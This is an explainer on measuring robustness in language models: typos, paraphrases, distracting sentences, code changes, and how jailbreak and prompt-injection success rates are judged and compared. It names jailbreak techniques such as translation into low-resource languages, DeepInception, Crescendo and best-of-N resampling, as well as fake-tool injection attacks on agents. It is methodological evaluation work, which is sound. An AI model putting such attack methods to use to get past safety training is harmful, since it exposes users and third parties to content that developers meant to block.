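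Zhu and colleagues damaged the text less, changing one character in a tenth of the words. Keyboard typos replace a letter with one next to it on the keyboard, and swaps exchange two adjacent letters. The scores below are averages over four tasks: BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage), PIQA (physical common sense), HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) and GSM8K. The OpenAI models answered 100 items per task, and Qwen3.5-9B answered 1,000.

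| Model | Unaltered | Keyboard typos | Swapped letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, reasoning off | 90.8 | 81.5 | 85.8 |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 90.5 | 75.8 | 81.8 |
| GPT-4o | 87.8 | 79.8 | 81.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 86.9 | 73.2 | 70.2 |

Adding "um" or "you know" had almost no effect on the open-weight models. Zhu and colleagues argue that typos do more damage because they break a familiar word into unfamiliar fragments. When they gave four models the fragments of the original words instead, accuracy recovered completely. Ordinary ways of repairing the prompts were unreliable. When Llama 3.1 8B rewrote the damaged prompts, its BoolQ accuracy fell from 73% to 13% because the rewriting changed passages that the questions depended on.

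The largest losses were often in mathematics, but part of that result is probably due to alterations that made the problems invalid. Among GSM8K problems that four open-weight models had first solved, swapping characters led to a wrong answer 77% of the time if the swap changed a number and 33% otherwise. If "15 apples" becomes "51 apples", a person can't recover the original number either. Romanou and colleagues avoided this by not adding typos to equations and mathematical expressions.

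Damaged numbers probably don't explain the losses on common-sense questions, such as GPT-5.4's fall from 95% to 79% on PIQA under keyboard typos with reasoning off. The size of the effect on GSM8K remains uncertain because two results are hard to reconcile. Swapped letters reduced Llama 3.1 8B from 69.8% to 42.0% in Zhu and colleagues' main experiment, but only from 69.4% to 68.2% in a controlled experiment with the same share of damaged words.

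*Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) found a similar contrast between tasks. Typos in a tenth of the text barely affected the Qwen models on natural language inference. On maths problems in several languages, accuracy fell from about 40% to about 27% at the highest noise level.

### Irrelevant sentences in maths problems

An irrelevant sentence with another number in it is harder to dismiss than an "um", as Jia and Liang showed with distracting sentences in 2017. *DAGGER* (2026) added distracting sentences to maths problems and gave the models five worked examples with step-by-step solutions. Qwen 2.5 3B's score fell from 53.7% to 13.0% on one dataset. Sentences about a related person or object did the most damage, because the models confused the quantities in them with the ones in the question.

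Reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering, did better but still lost 14 to 20 points. They also used about five times as many tokens.

A model's accuracy can drop only slightly because it was already low. Llama 3 8B lost only 3.2 points on one of the datasets, but it had solved just 26.4% of the unaltered problems.

Zhu and colleagues also tested problems that already contained an irrelevant sentence. Swapping letters in the part needed for the solution lowered four models' scores by 21.0 points on average, while similar changes to the irrelevant sentence lowered them by 2.5. Tests that use random typos will therefore miss much of the harm a deliberate attacker could do by choosing which words to alter.

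### New inputs and new names in code

For code, researchers can get the correct answer by running the altered program, so they don't need people to judge it. Spiess and colleagues used this to test programs with new inputs, which change the correct output as the edits in a contrast set do, and with renamed variables, which leave it the same.

| Model | Original inputs | New inputs, average | All ten new inputs right | Renamed variables |
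|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Nano | 96.8% | 96.6% | 82.8% | 93.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 99.1% | 79.6% | 56.1% | 75.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.1% | 99.4% | 97.2% | 98.4% |

GPT-5.2's score of 99% seems to have depended on the published programs, inputs and prompt. New inputs, new names, rewritten code and a new prompt each lowered it to between 75% and 80%. Training on the benchmark could explain these drops, though the results don't prove that GPT-5.2 was trained on it.

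Spiess and colleagues were surprised that the smaller GPT-5 Nano did better, and suggest that compressing a larger model may have made the smaller one less prone to overfitting. All three models ran at their default settings, so they may also have differed in how much they reasoned before answering.

The original prompt also did not mention that a program could end in an error, and GPT-5.2 predicted the right error for only 14.8% of the inputs that caused one. When the prompt mentioned errors and included an example, the figure rose to 80.6%. Most of the original failures came from the prompt rather than from an inability to follow the code.

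### Random rewordings and chosen ones

A claim about a model's robustness to paraphrasing can refer to any of three measurements. A researcher can average the model's accuracy over random rewordings, count an item as wrong if the model fails on any of k rewordings, or use the model's answers to search for the worst wording.

A model's average score can change very little when its prompts are paraphrased. In *Say It Another Way* (2025), Gemma3-12B scored 56.7% with the original prompts on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, and 55.5% and 54.3% with two kinds of paraphrase. But a model can keep the same average while getting different questions wrong, so these figures don't measure how many answers changed.

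Spiess and colleagues' results show how far an average can be from a worst case, although they changed inputs rather than wording. GPT-5.2 got 79.6% of the new inputs right but all ten right for only 56.1% of the programs. If its errors had been independent, it would have got all ten right for about 10%:

$$0.796^{10} \approx 0.10$$

The errors must therefore have clustered in certain programs. A developer could find many of those programs by testing a few inputs for each.

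In *Hallucination-R1*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to write paraphrases of factual questions that keep the meaning but cause wrong answers. The training feedback came from Qwen2.5-3B, a small model. They then tested the trained model against other models, counting only questions that each had first answered correctly. The table shows how often one paraphrase made a model fail, and how often at least one of five did.

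| Model | Questions | First answered correctly | Wrong on one paraphrase | Wrong on any of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | SimpleQuestions | 5,437 | 9.9% | 26.0% |
| GPT-5 | TruthfulQA | 645 | 6.2% | 14.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | TruthfulQA | 466 | 41.9% | 55.2% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | TruthfulQA | 374 | 48.4% | 86.9% |

GPT-5 answered 54.9% of SimpleQuestions correctly in their original wording. Its accuracy would be about 49% with one paraphrase and about 41% with the worst of five paraphrases.

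Two features of the experiment may inflate the failure rates. During training, a language model, DeepSeek-V3, checked whether each paraphrase kept the original meaning, and the paraphraser was rewarded only when its paraphrase passed this check and caused a wrong answer. Like other searches for failures, this training could have favoured invalid examples, specifically paraphrases whose changes in meaning DeepSeek-V3 tends to miss.

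The other feature is that questions were selected because the model had answered them correctly once. A model whose answers vary from run to run would get some of them wrong even if the researchers repeated the original wording five times. *Toward Automated Robustness Evaluation of Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) checked for this variation by retesting models on the altered problems they had already answered incorrectly, which helps to separate lasting failures from chance errors.

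None of these studies reports all three quantities for the same model and questions. The worst-of-five result for GPT-5 comes from a paraphraser trained to fool a different model, so it isn't a worst case found by searching against GPT-5. A search that used GPT-5's own answers might find more failures.

Researchers also can't easily pick out the worst wording in advance. According to *Same Question, Different Words* (2025), earlier attempts to do so from a prompt's probability or the model's internal state had failed. The paper found that the worst paraphrase tended to be further from the original in an embedding space, but this distance correlated with the loss of performance at only 0.36. Distant paraphrases are also more likely to change the meaning.

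### Have size, reasoning and accuracy brought robustness?

Larger models are often more robust, as *RoParQ* found for paraphrases. Llama 3.1 8B lost an average of 11.5 points, and the 70B version lost 5.7, when averaged over the most damaging change in each of Romanou and colleagues' four groups of changes.

Size helped much less, however, when the only change was damaged words. The most harmful change of this kind lowered the scores of the Qwen models with 4, 8 and 32 billion parameters by 9.3, 8.5 and 7.5 points. Size made no clear difference to how well the Qwen2.5 models handled Yu and colleagues' paraphrases of TruthfulQA. The models with 3, 7 and 32 billion parameters failed on at least one of five paraphrases for 87.0%, 85.8% and 86.9% of the questions.

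Longer reasoning has mixed effects. It reduced the damage from distracting sentences in *DAGGER*, but Romanou and colleagues found only a small benefit when they asked Claude Opus 4.5 to reason step by step. Across 83,870 questions, the model's accuracy fell by 2.4 points with reasoning (from 93.0% to 90.6%) and by 2.8 points without it (from 92.0% to 89.2%).

Keyboard typos lowered GPT-5.4's score by 14.7 points with high reasoning and by 9.3 points with reasoning off. Zhu and colleagues conclude that reasoning amplifies the damage, but the difference between the two drops is weak evidence for this, because each average covers only 400 items and has a margin of error of about four points. *AgentNoiseBench* (2026), which added noise to users' messages and the output of software tools, found no close relation between reasoning ability and robustness. Reasoning models often invented explanations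 for the noise instead of ignoring it.

DeepSeek-R1 is a reasoning model built on the same base as DeepSeek-V3. It answered more TruthfulQA questions correctly than V3 in their original wording, but reasoning did not make those answers more stable. A single paraphrase of each question by Yu and colleagues made R1 fail on 41.9% of the questions it had first answered correctly, compared with 41.7% for V3.

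A larger drop in accuracy does not always mean a worse model. Step-by-step reasoning raised GPT-4o's accuracy on 100 GSM8K problems from 42% to 90%. When letters in the problems were swapped, GPT-4o scored 40% without reasoning and 70% with it. Reasoning increased the drop from 2 points to 20, but anyone who expects misspelled questions would still do better with it. Researchers should report the score on the altered problems as well as the drop.

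High clean accuracy does not guarantee robustness. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026), Qwen3-235B had the highest accuracy of six models on the original questions, 83.3%, but its accuracy dropped 14.6 points when the questions referred to things indirectly. GPT-4o's accuracy started at 58.8% and did not drop. However, GPT-5 had the highest clean accuracy and by far the lowest failure rates in Yu and colleagues' experiment, and Gemini 3 Pro was both accurate and robust on code.

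Clean accuracy may still be a fair guide to which models are better overall. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) tested 34 models on paraphrased benchmark questions. Most scored lower than on the originals, but the models' ranking stayed largely the same. Romanou and colleagues report that a single alteration changed the ranking of six open-weight models in 63% of cases, counting even a swap between two models with nearly equal scores. The rank correlation with the original order was still between 0.84 and 0.89 for paraphrases, but below 0.7 for quotation marks and blank lines.

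GPT-5.4 is the newest frontier model in these experiments, which tested it only on typos, using 100 items per task. Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro all date from late 2025. There appear to be no published results for a frontier model released in 2026 on paraphrased questions, distracting sentences in maths problems or altered code.

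## Can attack success be measured when the output is free text?

In a multiple-choice test or a programming task, a program can check a model's answer. The success of many attacks on current language models is harder to check. In a jailbreak, the attacker tries to get help that the developer trained the model to refuse, such as writing a phishing email. Other attacks try to divert a model from its user's task, for example through instructions in a document it reads. Robustness against these attacks means that the model keeps refusing or keeps to its task.

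No stored answer can cover every way a model might comply with a request. Refusals can also be worded in any way, and a response that doesn't refuse may still be useless to the attacker. A judge therefore has to decide whether each attack succeeded. The judge can be a person, a fixed rule or, very often, another language model. Responses also vary between runs, so the same request may be refused once and fulfilled the next time.

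Researchers still summarise the results as an ASR. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, give a common version for n requests with up to k responses each:

$$\mathrm{ASR}_{J,k} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\left[J(q_i, y_{ij}) = 1 \ \text{ for at least one } j \le k\right]$$

Here qᵢ is a request, yᵢⱼ is the j-th response to it, and J is the judge's verdict, which equals 1 for a successful attack. The ASR is a share of requests, so a request that gets one harmful response in a hundred counts as much as one that gets a hundred. The researcher chooses both J and k, and different choices can produce very different ASRs for the same model.

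### Repeated attempts

Suppose that each attempt on a request succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of at least one success in k attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

If each attempt has a 5% chance of success on every request, at least one of ten attempts succeeds on 40% of the requests. If the chance is 10% for half the requests and zero for the other half, the single-attempt attack success rate is still 5%, but at least one of ten attempts succeeds on only 33% of the requests.

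| Attempts per request | p = 0.05 on every request | p = 0.10 on half, 0 on half |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 40% | 33% |
| 100 | 99% | 50% |

To tell these two models apart, researchers have to make several attempts and keep a separate count for each request.

The number of attempts can also change which attack looks stronger. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran two attacks against GPT-4.1-mini. The one with the lower ASR after one attempt per request had the higher ASR after 15.

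Testing thousands of attempts is expensive, so Feng and colleagues estimate the result from a smaller number. They assume that the success probabilities of the requests follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. From the ASR after n attempts, they predict the ASR after N:

$$\mathrm{ASR}_N \approx 1 - (1-\mathrm{ASR}_n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha}$$

The researchers estimate α from the counts for each request. α is small when many requests have a success probability close to zero. If 100 attempts give an ASR of 60%, the formula predicts 84% after 1,000 attempts with α = 0.4 but only 68% with α = 0.1. In Feng and colleagues' tests, predictions from 100 attempts per request differed from the actual ASR after 1,000 attempts by less than two percentage points on average, compared with 12 for a simpler method.

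Under a beta distribution, every request has a success probability above zero, so the formula implies that every request will eventually succeed. This would be wrong for the second model in the table, whose ASR never rises above 50%.

Sampling many responses to each request can produce a high attack success rate (ASR) even without an attack. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 unaltered harmful requests to Llama 2-7B. With one response per request, all three of their judges gave an ASR of 0%, but with 100 responses per request, the ASR was 100%, 80% or 50%, depending on the judge. The temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words, was ordinary.

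Even the 50% ASR could result from a small chance of success per attempt. If each attempt succeeded with a probability of 0.7% on every request, 100 attempts per request would give an ASR of 50%, and a single pass through all 50 requests would show no success about 70% of the time. But a judge that wrongly flagged 0.7% of harmless responses could produce the same 50% from a model that never helped. Much of the 50% was probably real, since an informal reading of the responses gave an ASR of about 42%.

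### Three judges, three rankings

Nguyen and colleagues also ran eight attacks on three small open-weight models, using the same 50 requests. Their first judge, a keyword rule, counted an attack as successful if the response contained no phrase from a list of refusal phrases. The second was a classifier trained on human preferences between pairs of responses. The third was the language model Qwen3-30B, which checked for a refusal and, if there was none, rated how specific and convincing the response was. The table shows the average ASR over the three models for four of the attacks.

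| Attack | Keyword rule | Classifier | Model judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-resource languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| PAIR | 91.3% | 46.0% | 20.7% |
| DeepInception | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasive prompts | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |

The first attack, which translates requests into languages such as Zulu, ranked first of the eight under the keyword rule and last under the model judge. The researchers read 50 of one model's final responses and found that 31 merely translated the request back into English. These responses contain no refusal phrase, so the keyword rule counts them as successes.

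The other disagreements are harder to settle. The classifier never judged DeepInception successful, but the model judge often did, and Nguyen and colleagues had no independent human labels to show which was right. The table also compares whole scoring procedures, because the judges were given different selections of responses. When an attack produced several responses, the keyword rule counted a success if any of them lacked a refusal phrase, while the classifier scored only one, picked by another program.

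Let a be the true share of successful attacks, t the share of real successes that the judge recognises and f the share of failures that it wrongly flags. The judge then reports

$$\text{reported ASR} = t\,a + f\,(1-a)$$

Suppose attack A really succeeds on 30% of requests and attack B on 20%. The judge correctly labels 90% of both attacks' successes, but wrongly labels 5% of A's failures and 25% of B's as successes. The measured success rates are then 30.5% for A and 38% for B, which reverses their order. Using the same judge for both attacks therefore does not guarantee a fair comparison.

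### How often are judges wrong?

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, March 2026) audited automated judges using 6,642 human labels. The labeled responses came from four open-weight models, which received harmful requests either unaltered or through one of four attacks. People rated each response from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and a rating of 3 or more counted as harmful.

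The researchers tested four judges on 2,746 of these responses, split equally between harmful and harmless for every combination of model and attack, so guessing would be right half the time. Many of the judges' results were close to that. On responses to unaltered requests, one judge's accuracy ranged from 45% for Llama-3.1-8B to 58% for the larger Gemma model. Changing the score at which a judge flags a response did not solve the problem. Another judge scored a random harmful response above a random harmless one between 48% and 64% of the time, depending on the attack.

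To save labour, Schwinn and colleagues labelled only responses that a fifth automated judge had already flagged as harmful. This removed most plain refusals, which are easy to recognise, and left the disputed cases, so the figures don't show that judges do no better than chance on everything a model writes. Because the unflagged responses were not labelled, the audit also cannot measure how many harmful responses the fifth judge missed.

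An ASR counts flagged responses as successes, though, so errors on them matter most. By the paper's counts, only 1,437 of the 6,642 flagged responses (22%) were harmful. The paper also gives the share as 78%, but 22% fits its report that higher harm ratings were rarer than lower ones.

The audit corrects an ASR by multiplying it by the judge's precision, the share of flagged responses that are really harmful. In one comparison, an attack called Best-of-N had the highest reported ASR and the lowest corrected one. Best-of-N can make up to 10,000 attempts on each request, which gives the judge many chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses, and its errors are independent, it has about a 39% chance of flagging at least one of 50 harmless responses.

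Multiplying by precision is only a rough correction. Suppose a judge with 30% precision flags five responses to the same request. If its errors were independent, the chance that at least one was really harmful would be 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. Schwinn and colleagues therefore recommend collecting several flagged responses per request instead of stopping at the first. The true chance would probably be lower than 83%, because judges did much worse on some requests than on others.

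Adding more judges helps less than one might expect. On some requests in the audit, the judges agreed almost unanimously and were wrong. In other studies, judges disagreed widely. *ShallowDefend* (2026) found only moderate correlations between judges' verdicts on the same responses, and in *MultiBreak* (2026) two newly released judges gave ASRs that differed by about 30% on each of two models.

Some disagreement comes from differing definitions of success. The human raters in the audit counted a response as harmful if the model tried to comply, even if its instructions would not have worked. A judge that looks for usable information would disagree with them about those responses without being wrong. Researchers can write their own definition into a judge's instructions, but this may have little effect. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, tested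 13 judges and found that they were unlikely to change their verdicts when the definition differed from the one they already applied.

### Verdicts that change from run to run

A model judge can also give different verdicts on the same response. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) measured the effects of this and other sources of randomness using four attacks, five open-weight models and two judges. They counted a jailbreak as successful only if the judge returned k verdicts of "harmful" in a row, where k = 1 is the usual practice.

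| Change | Effect on the ASR |
|---|---|
| Requiring ten harmful verdicts instead of one | 12 to 24 points lower |
| Raising the judge's temperature from 0 to 1, with ten verdicts required | 15 to 54 points lower |
| Making the attack's own search require ten harmful verdicts instead of one | 12 to 30 points higher |
| Raising the target model's temperature from 0 to 1 | Up to 18 points, in no consistent direction |
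| Repeating the attack with another random seed | Usually up to 20 points |

The 54-point fall was for an attack called Crescendo, whose ASR dropped from 86% to 32%. The paper's list of contributions describes this as an inflation of the single-verdict ASR, but the detailed results show a fall under the ten-verdict rule. Such a large fall is possible because a response that the judge flags 90% of the time has only a 35% chance of ten harmful verdicts in a row.

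Monteuuis and colleagues say that a single verdict overstates the ASR, but this depends on what the ASR is meant to measure. In one of their examples, the judge always flags seven of ten responses and flags the other three half the time. A single round of verdicts gives an ASR between 70% and 100%, averaging 85%. Counting only the responses that the judge flags ten times out of ten almost always gives 70%. The single verdict is a noisy estimate of how often the judge flags a response, while the stricter rule counts the responses it flags reliably. Both are legitimate, but readers need to know which one a paper used.

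With the judge's temperature at 0, the attack success rate was the same whether the judge gave one verdict or ten. This setting removes the variation between verdicts, but a judge that is wrong about a response will then be wrong every time. Temperature 0 also doesn't guarantee identical outputs from a commercial service. When the researchers sent harmless prompts to two Claude models ten times each at this setting, the outputs matched exactly 98.5% of the time for Haiku 4.5 but only 58.5% for Sonnet 4.6.

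The sizes of the effects are uncertain. The paper describes its evaluation set as ten prompts in one place and 1,000 in another. With ten prompts, a single changed result moves the attack success rate by ten percentage points. All the models were open-weight and had fairly weak safety training, so the effects may differ for leading commercial models.

### Fixed rules and model judges

When a model uses software tools, researchers can often check what it did instead of interpreting what it wrote. *COPEX* (Birhan, Rostamzadeh and colleagues, 2026) tests whether such models keep to their task when an attacker controls part of the information or software around them. For some attacks, a fixed rule searches the record of the run for a particular event, such as a call to a fake tool whose name resembles a real one. For others, a model judge reads the record and decides whether the attacker achieved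 their goal.

To compare the two methods, Birhan and colleagues scored the same six attacks both ways, with Claude Opus 4.7 as the judge.

| Model | ASR, fixed rules | ASR, model judge |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.0% | 73.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 73.3% | 80.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 | 83.3% | 86.7% |
| Grok 4.3 | 80.0% | 93.3% |
| Average | 76.7% | 83.3% |

Gemini 3.1 looks the most vulnerable under the fixed rules, and Grok 4.3 looks the most vulnerable under the judge. Each success rate comes from only 30 trials, so one trial changes it by 3.3 points. Across all four models, the success rate was 100 of 120 under the judge and 92 of 120 under the rules. If the two sets of trials are independent, the margin of error on this 6.7-point difference is about ten points, so chance could explain it.

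The overall gap between the rule and the judge is small partly because larger differences on individual attacks cancel out. For the fake tool, every model had an ASR of 60% under the rule and 100% under the judge. The rule recorded only whether the model called the tool, whereas the judge also assessed whether the model trusted or acted on the tool's output. For a fake server, the average ASR was higher under the rule (95%) than under the judge (80%).

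A fixed rule always scores the same output the same way, but someone still has to choose the right event to look for. In one of Birhan and colleagues' attacks, the attacker redirects network traffic where the model cannot see it. The attack succeeded every time against all nine models in the main benchmark. This result is useful for assessing the system, but it doesn't measure the models' judgement.

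Two model judges, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5, also scored the same saved records. They agreed on 84.2% of 1,892 verdicts. Both ranked the same three models as most robust and the same one as least robust, but they ordered the five in between differently. Llama-3.2's attack success rate was 74.1% with Haiku as the judge and 50.5% with GPT-5.5.

GPT-5.5 counted more successful attacks than Haiku did against the two Claude models and fewer against the other seven, including itself. Each judge may favour its own family, but the evidence is inconclusive because GPT-5.5's counts were furthest below Haiku's for Llama-3.2 and Qwen-2.5, which belong to neither family.

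### Intervals and a ranking of seven models

Niloy and Rahaman (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, sent 250 harmful prompts to each of seven open-weight models and scored one response per prompt from each model. Their rule-based judge counted a response as a success if it was at least 50 characters long and contained no listed refusal phrase. Their content judge, a language model, counted a response as a success if it gave full or partial harmful help. The intervals in the table come from the usual formula for a proportion of 250 items.

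| Model | ASR, content judge | 95% interval | ASR, rule-based judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 17.2% | 13–22% | 16.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.4% | 14–23% | 40.8% |
| Phi-4-14B | 20.0% | 15–25% | 11.2% |
| Gemma2-9B | 26.0% | 21–31% | 18.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.2% | 24–35% | 22.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 30.8% | 25–37% | 39.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 62.0% | 56–68% | 39.6% |

Under the content judge, Mistral-7B is clearly the most vulnerable model, but the three least vulnerable are too close to rank. Llama-3.1-8B has the second-lowest attack success rate there but the highest under the rule-based judge, where its interval of 35% to 47% lies entirely above its interval under the content judge. The intervals don't account for errors by the judges.

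Much of the difference came from punctuation. The list of refusal phrases used straight apostrophes, so the rule missed refusals such as "I can’t" when the model used a curly apostrophe. This mismatch accounts for at least 49 of Llama-3.1-8B's 102 supposed successes. Without those 49, its ASR would be 21.2%, close to the content judge's figure.

The results also depend on how success is defined. If only responses that give full harmful help count as successes, Mistral-7B's attack success rate drops from 62.0% to 8.8%, and Llama-3.1-8B becomes the most robust model, at 0.4%. Niloy and Rahaman chose the broader definition after seeing the content judge's results.

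The content judge's ranking is not established either. The judge saw only the first 500 characters of each response, and a preliminary check by a non-expert found much lower rates of harm than the judge did. The judge, Phi-4-14B, was also one of the seven models tested. It did not obviously favour itself, since it ranked third under its own verdicts and first under the rule.

### When can two figures be compared?

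In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) liken attack success rates (ASRs) to survival rates in medical trials. A new treatment isn't shown to be better if more patients survive two years on it than survive three years on the old one. They argue that jailbreak comparisons often have the same kind of flaw, for example when one attack's ASR after a single attempt is compared with another's best result from many attempts.

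They set two conditions for a meaningful comparison. The first, conceptual coherence, is that both figures estimate quantities that make sense to compare. The second, measurement validity, is that each figure estimates its quantity accurately. For the second, they distinguish the judge from the true criterion of success, such as an expert's reading of a company's policy. Researchers want to know whether an attack succeeded by the true criterion, but they usually have only the judge's imperfect estimate.

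In practice, five things have to be the same before a difference between two ASRs can be put down to the models or the attacks:

- The requests, because some are much easier to succeed with than others.
- The attempts allowed, including the number of separate searches and the rule for stopping.
- The sampling settings of the model and, if it is a language model, of the judge.
- The judge, including its version, instructions and threshold.
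- The definition of success, including whether partial help counts and whether one harmful response is enough.

Nguyen and colleagues show that the ranking of two attacks can reverse when both get the same number of attempts. Against the model Vicuna-7B, DeepInception had an ASR of 32% with one response per request, while an attack that rewrites the request had 64% with up to 25. When both could produce at most five responses, DeepInception's ASR rose to 66% and the rewriting attack's fell to 16%. This limit also reduced the rewriting attack's searches from five to one, so the number of responses may not explain the whole reversal. Even with equal numbers of responses, one attack can use far more computing power than another.

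A fair comparison also needs a baseline of unaltered requests with the same number of attempts. Llama 2-7B's ASR on plain requests was 0% on a single try, but the model judge put it at 50% after 100 repetitions. An attack that also scored 50% after 100 attempts would have added nothing, though it would look effective compared with the single-try result.

Even when researchers use the same judge throughout, its errors can differ between attacks or models. They therefore need human labels on a sample of responses from each attack and each model they compare. The sample should include responses the judge did not flag, to catch successful attacks that it missed. As with altered reviews, people should also confirm that each alteration has not changed what is being requested.

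There is a good case for keeping the ASR when these details are reported. It counts concrete events, and a reader with the saved responses can check them or rescore them with a better judge. A developer can use it to compare two versions of a model under the same procedure. Average harm scores avoid a cut-off between success and failure, but they depend just as much on a judge.

Some rankings also stay the same despite considerable noise. In Monteuuis and colleagues' tests, the absolute figures changed by tens of points, but PAIR stayed ahead of TAP and TAP ahead of Best-of-N whether the judge had to return one harmful verdict or ten. In Feng and colleagues' experiment, however, the ranking changed with the number of attempts, so an ASR is most useful when reported as a curve over the number of attempts, with the other conditions fixed.

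## What does a low adversarial score say about a model in use?

Suppose a text classifier has 95% clean accuracy and 30% adversarial accuracy. A social network that uses it to block abusive messages has good reason to worry about the 30%, because some users will keep rewording a message until it gets through. A shop that uses the same classifier to sort customer reviews may have little reason to worry, since its customers aren't trying to fool it.

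Carlini and colleagues list three common reasons for testing robustness: to defend against real attackers, to find out how badly a model can perform, and to measure progress that ordinary accuracy doesn't capture. The method depends on the reason, so testing a spam filter against outsiders who can't see the underlying model is very different from looking for the worst case in a self-driving car's vision system.

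### Security and evaluation

Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?*, make a similar argument about text. The team, which released RobTest a year later, distinguishes four uses of adversarial examples:

- In security, they reveal practical dangers in models that people have a motive to fool.
- In evaluation, they measure how well a model handles varied inputs that differ from its training data.
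- In explanation, they help to show how a model reaches its decisions.
- In training, they serve as extra data that can improve accuracy and robustness.

Chen and colleagues complain that most researchers mix these uses. Many claim to expose security problems but test sentiment analysis or natural language inference. They also tend to give the attacker the model's confidence scores, whereas someone trying to get an abusive message past a filter learns only whether the message got through.

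For security research, Chen and colleagues would give priority to fooling the model, keeping the harmful meaning, and using few queries and little computing time. Small changes and fluent writing come second. In the other three uses, researchers want to improve a model they already have, so Chen and colleagues would give them full access to its parameters. By this reasoning, attacks that need confidence scores but not parameters, such as TextFooler, don't suit security research or the other uses well. That seems too strict for evaluation, because a company that rents a model may want to test it when it can see the model's confidence scores but not its parameters.

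The team then attacked BERT classifiers on ten security datasets, showing the attacker only the classifiers' final decisions. Their own attack, ROCKET, makes random misspellings and adds irrelevant words. The table gives attack success rates on two spam datasets and two datasets of abusive messages.

| Attack | Spam (SpamAssassin) | Spam (Enron) | Abuse (HSOL) | Abuse (Jigsaw) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
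| TextFooler | 0.2% | 0.1% | 10.4% | 12.5% |
| BERT-Attack | 2.2% | 1.4% | 56.8% | 40.4% |
| DeepWordBug, stronger setting | 0.0% | 0.0% | 85.4% | 57.6% |
| ROCKET | 1.1% | 6.5% | 72.4% | 64.2% |

All four attacks did far worse against the spam filters than against the abuse detectors, so the ASR on one task is a poor guide to the ASR on another. The low figures don't show that spam filters are secure, because Chen and colleagues tested only one type of model and the attacks altered existing emails, while a real spammer can write a new one.

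Some of the successes on abusive messages were also invalid because the altered messages lost their harmful meaning. Annotators gave ROCKET 1.98 and BERT-Attack 0.35 on a scale where 2 means that every altered message kept its harmful meaning.

### Do attackers have to hide their changes?

Chen and colleagues argue that attackers don't need to make their changes imperceptible. Someone who posts abuse wants readers to understand it and doesn't care whether they notice the unusual spelling.

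Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, had reached a similar conclusion, mainly about images. They looked for a real product or service where an attack would work only if nobody could tell the altered input from the original, and found no compelling case. A spammer, for example, can write a message from scratch, as long as it delivers the advertisement.

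According to Gilmer and colleagues, the human audience can have different relationships to the attacker. Viewers of a pirated boxing match and readers of a pirated PDF are on the attacker's side, and other audiences are neutral. But an attacker walking past a face-recognition camera must avoid raising the suspicion of a guard who is watching.

The recipient of a phishing email is in a similar position to the guard. The security company Cisco Talos monitored such emails from March 2024 to July 2025 and reported in *Too salty to handle* that hidden text was far more common in spam and other malicious emails than in legitimate ones. The recipient sees an ordinary message, but the filter may also read the hidden text. A limit on the number of changed characters could therefore exclude an attack that the recipient would never notice. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that spam and fake news work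 better when they read naturally.

Attackers may also have to hide their changes from the defender. Le, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Perturbations in the Wild*, collected more than 600,000 altered spellings from texts people wrote online. They argue that a large-scale attack has to resemble human writing, or moderators and automatic tools will detect it.

To see how realistic existing attacks were, Le and colleagues generated misspellings of offensive words and searched for them in 34 million comments on news sites. They found 7.1% of the misspellings from TextBugger, 0.27% of those from DeepWordBug, and 55.7% of those from their own attack, which copies spellings from real texts.

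Unnatural changes were also easy to undo. In this test, DeepWordBug replaced letters with lookalike characters and had an ASR of 56% against a BERT model that detected toxic comments. The ASR fell to 4% after the researchers added a program that converted such characters back to ordinary letters.

Chen and colleagues are right that attackers don't generally need invisible changes, but many attackers still have to avoid looking suspicious to a recipient or a moderator. Gilmer and colleagues add that spam filtering is a repeated contest. A defender can collect examples of an attack and train the filter on them, so a score against an unchanging filter doesn't show how long the attack would keep working.

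### How often do failures occur?

A successful attack proves that a model can fail on a valid input, but not that it will fail often. For a spam filter, one failure may cause serious harm, because a spammer who finds a wording that works can send it a million times. To predict how well a model will serve ordinary users, a developer also needs to know how often inputs that cause failures occur.

Suppose that a certain typo changes a model's answer 30% of the time and appears in 2% of inputs. The share of all answers that it changes is

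$$0.02 \times 0.30 = 0.006$$

Even if every changed answer went from right to wrong, overall accuracy would fall by only 0.6 percentage points. The fall would be smaller if some answers went from wrong to right, or from one wrong answer to another. On a test set in which every item contained the typo, the same weakness could lower accuracy by up to 30 points. An attacker can put the typo in every message, so its 2% frequency in ordinary use gives no protection against attacks.

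A small average loss can still matter. A service that answers a million questions a day could make up to 6,000 extra errors because of this typo. If one group of users made the typo in 20% of their inputs, accuracy for that group could fall by up to six points.

The 30% also has to come from typos as people actually make them, because an attack that searches for the most damaging typo will produce a higher figure, just as TextFooler did far more damage than random substitutions.

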